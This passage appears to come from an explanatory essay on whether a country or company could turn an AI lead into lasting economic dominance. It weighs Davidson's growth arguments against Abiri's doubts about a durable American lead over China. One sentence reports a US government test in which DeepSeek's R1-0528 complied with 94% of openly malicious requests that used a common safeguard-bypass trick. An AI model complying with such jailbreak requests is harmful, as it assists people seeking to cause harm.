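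He thinks the United States might reach that size if it leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would take the United States from 25% to about 70%. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, since eight times a 25% share would exceed 100%. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives the United States about 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

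No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson answers that if every country's output fell to a third, their shares of world output would not change. A country with more than half of world output could accept the loss, separate from the others gradually, or threaten to cut off trade to get better terms. This assumes that losing trade would hurt every country about equally, but a country without Taiwan's chips might suffer more than one without American software.

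Davidson finds the diffusion of technology the most convincing objection. American companies would have strong reasons to sell AI services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. For example, an American AI might teach workers in German factories to build new robots. Local companies could then study the robots, and the German government could tax the profits.

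To prevent this, the American government would have to block a huge amount of profitable trade, including with democratic allies. Davidson considers that unlikely unless a small group seizes power or the United States and its allies join forces to outgrow authoritarian countries. One possible reply is Kokotajlo's argument that copying would stay at human speed. Davidson accepts that this might hold for a time, but expects followers to get similar AI once progress slows, perhaps while industry still has years of expansion ahead.

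Members of a winning coalition might also worry that some of them would be outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology or binding promise could hold the group together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from splitting off.

A country with a temporary economic lead might make it permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed the rest while it was ahead could keep its advantage after others had caught up technologically. It is unclear whether the country with the largest economy could take nearly all of these resources or only a share proportional to its economy.

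The argument that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone leaves out military responses. Followers that expected to end up powerless would still see the leader's growth as a threat, and those with nuclear weapons or the means to sabotage data centers would have time to react.

### Why a company's position differs

Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might extend by buying up most compute, lobbying for favorable rules or sabotaging competitors. It would then have to use that monopoly to build factories, machines and robots before a rival caught up.

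The second step requires very fast growth. The world's productive equipment and buildings are worth about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion of robots and factories that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson had earlier estimated that they would double about once a year soon after AI reaches the human level. At that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. He later judged faster doubling more plausible, because the company's AI might have improved far beyond the human level by then.

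A company has one advantage over a country because its managers can refuse any sale that would help a competitor. In a country with several leading companies, each one gains by making the sale itself. But a company lacks a state's legal powers and needs its government's permission or tolerance at every stage.

The American government has those powers, but private companies control the AI. The four premises are therefore most likely to all be true if the government and the leading company cooperate closely or the government takes over the leading project.

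### The dispute over protecting an American lead

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest, and says the administration is preparing for American AI dominance. Anthropic argues that democracies should lead because whoever builds the best AI will influence the rules for its use, and because the Chinese government could use AI to monitor and repress people without needing loyal officials.

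Anthropic also argues that a larger lead would make AI safer, because if Chinese developers were close behind, American companies would feel more pressure to release models quickly and governments would hesitate to regulate. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

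In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, the political effects of the lead help extend it. Better AI makes the United States a more attractive partner, its allies buy more American AI, and skilled people move to where the best work is happening. The reaction to the June order, a month after the paper appeared, showed how this could fail. Allies may see dependence on the United States as a danger when its government can cut off their access without warning.

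In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the "Durable Lead Assumption", his term for the belief that a burst of speed can produce a long-lasting gap. He cites Stanford's finding that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though American companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion for Chinese companies. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication, the movement of researchers and the limited effect of export controls.

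Abiri's figures show that the lead was vulnerable, but not that it was disappearing. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have closed by about May 2025, but Chinese models were still months behind in late 2026. Falling costs also help a follower less than he suggests. The cost of matching GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, but by then GPT-3 was no longer the leading model.

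Anthropic largely agrees that followers catch up quickly today, but thinks that stopping distillation and the evasion of chip controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with 11 times China's compute. In Gan's model, Chinese compute doubles every six months, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite a figure that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months. If both rates held, a rough calculation suggests that a Chinese developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute would match a new American model after about 12 months.

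If the Chinese developer's methods did not improve at all, it would need about 21 months. So the lower end of Anthropic's range looks reachable with a large advantage in compute. The upper end would require followers to barely improve their methods, which is hard to believe because they have invented several efficient ones themselves. AEI adds that a Chinese model that may rival Mythos in cybersecurity was reportedly trained on Chinese chips, which would make export controls less effective than Anthropic hopes.

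Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute, but its position differs somewhat from the one Abiri attacks. He objects to giving up safety rules to move faster, which he says accepts permanent risks for temporary benefits. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive endorsed mandatory testing before release and government power to block unsafe models. A country could adopt such rules and still restrict chips and distillation.

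The two sides differ more over how a leader would use the extra time. Anthropic hopes a lead would give democracies time to be careful, but a leader that slows down to make its AI safer gives up some of that lead. In the six-month example, a leader that stopped completely would lose its whole lead in a year. So far the leading companies have mostly used better AI to move faster.
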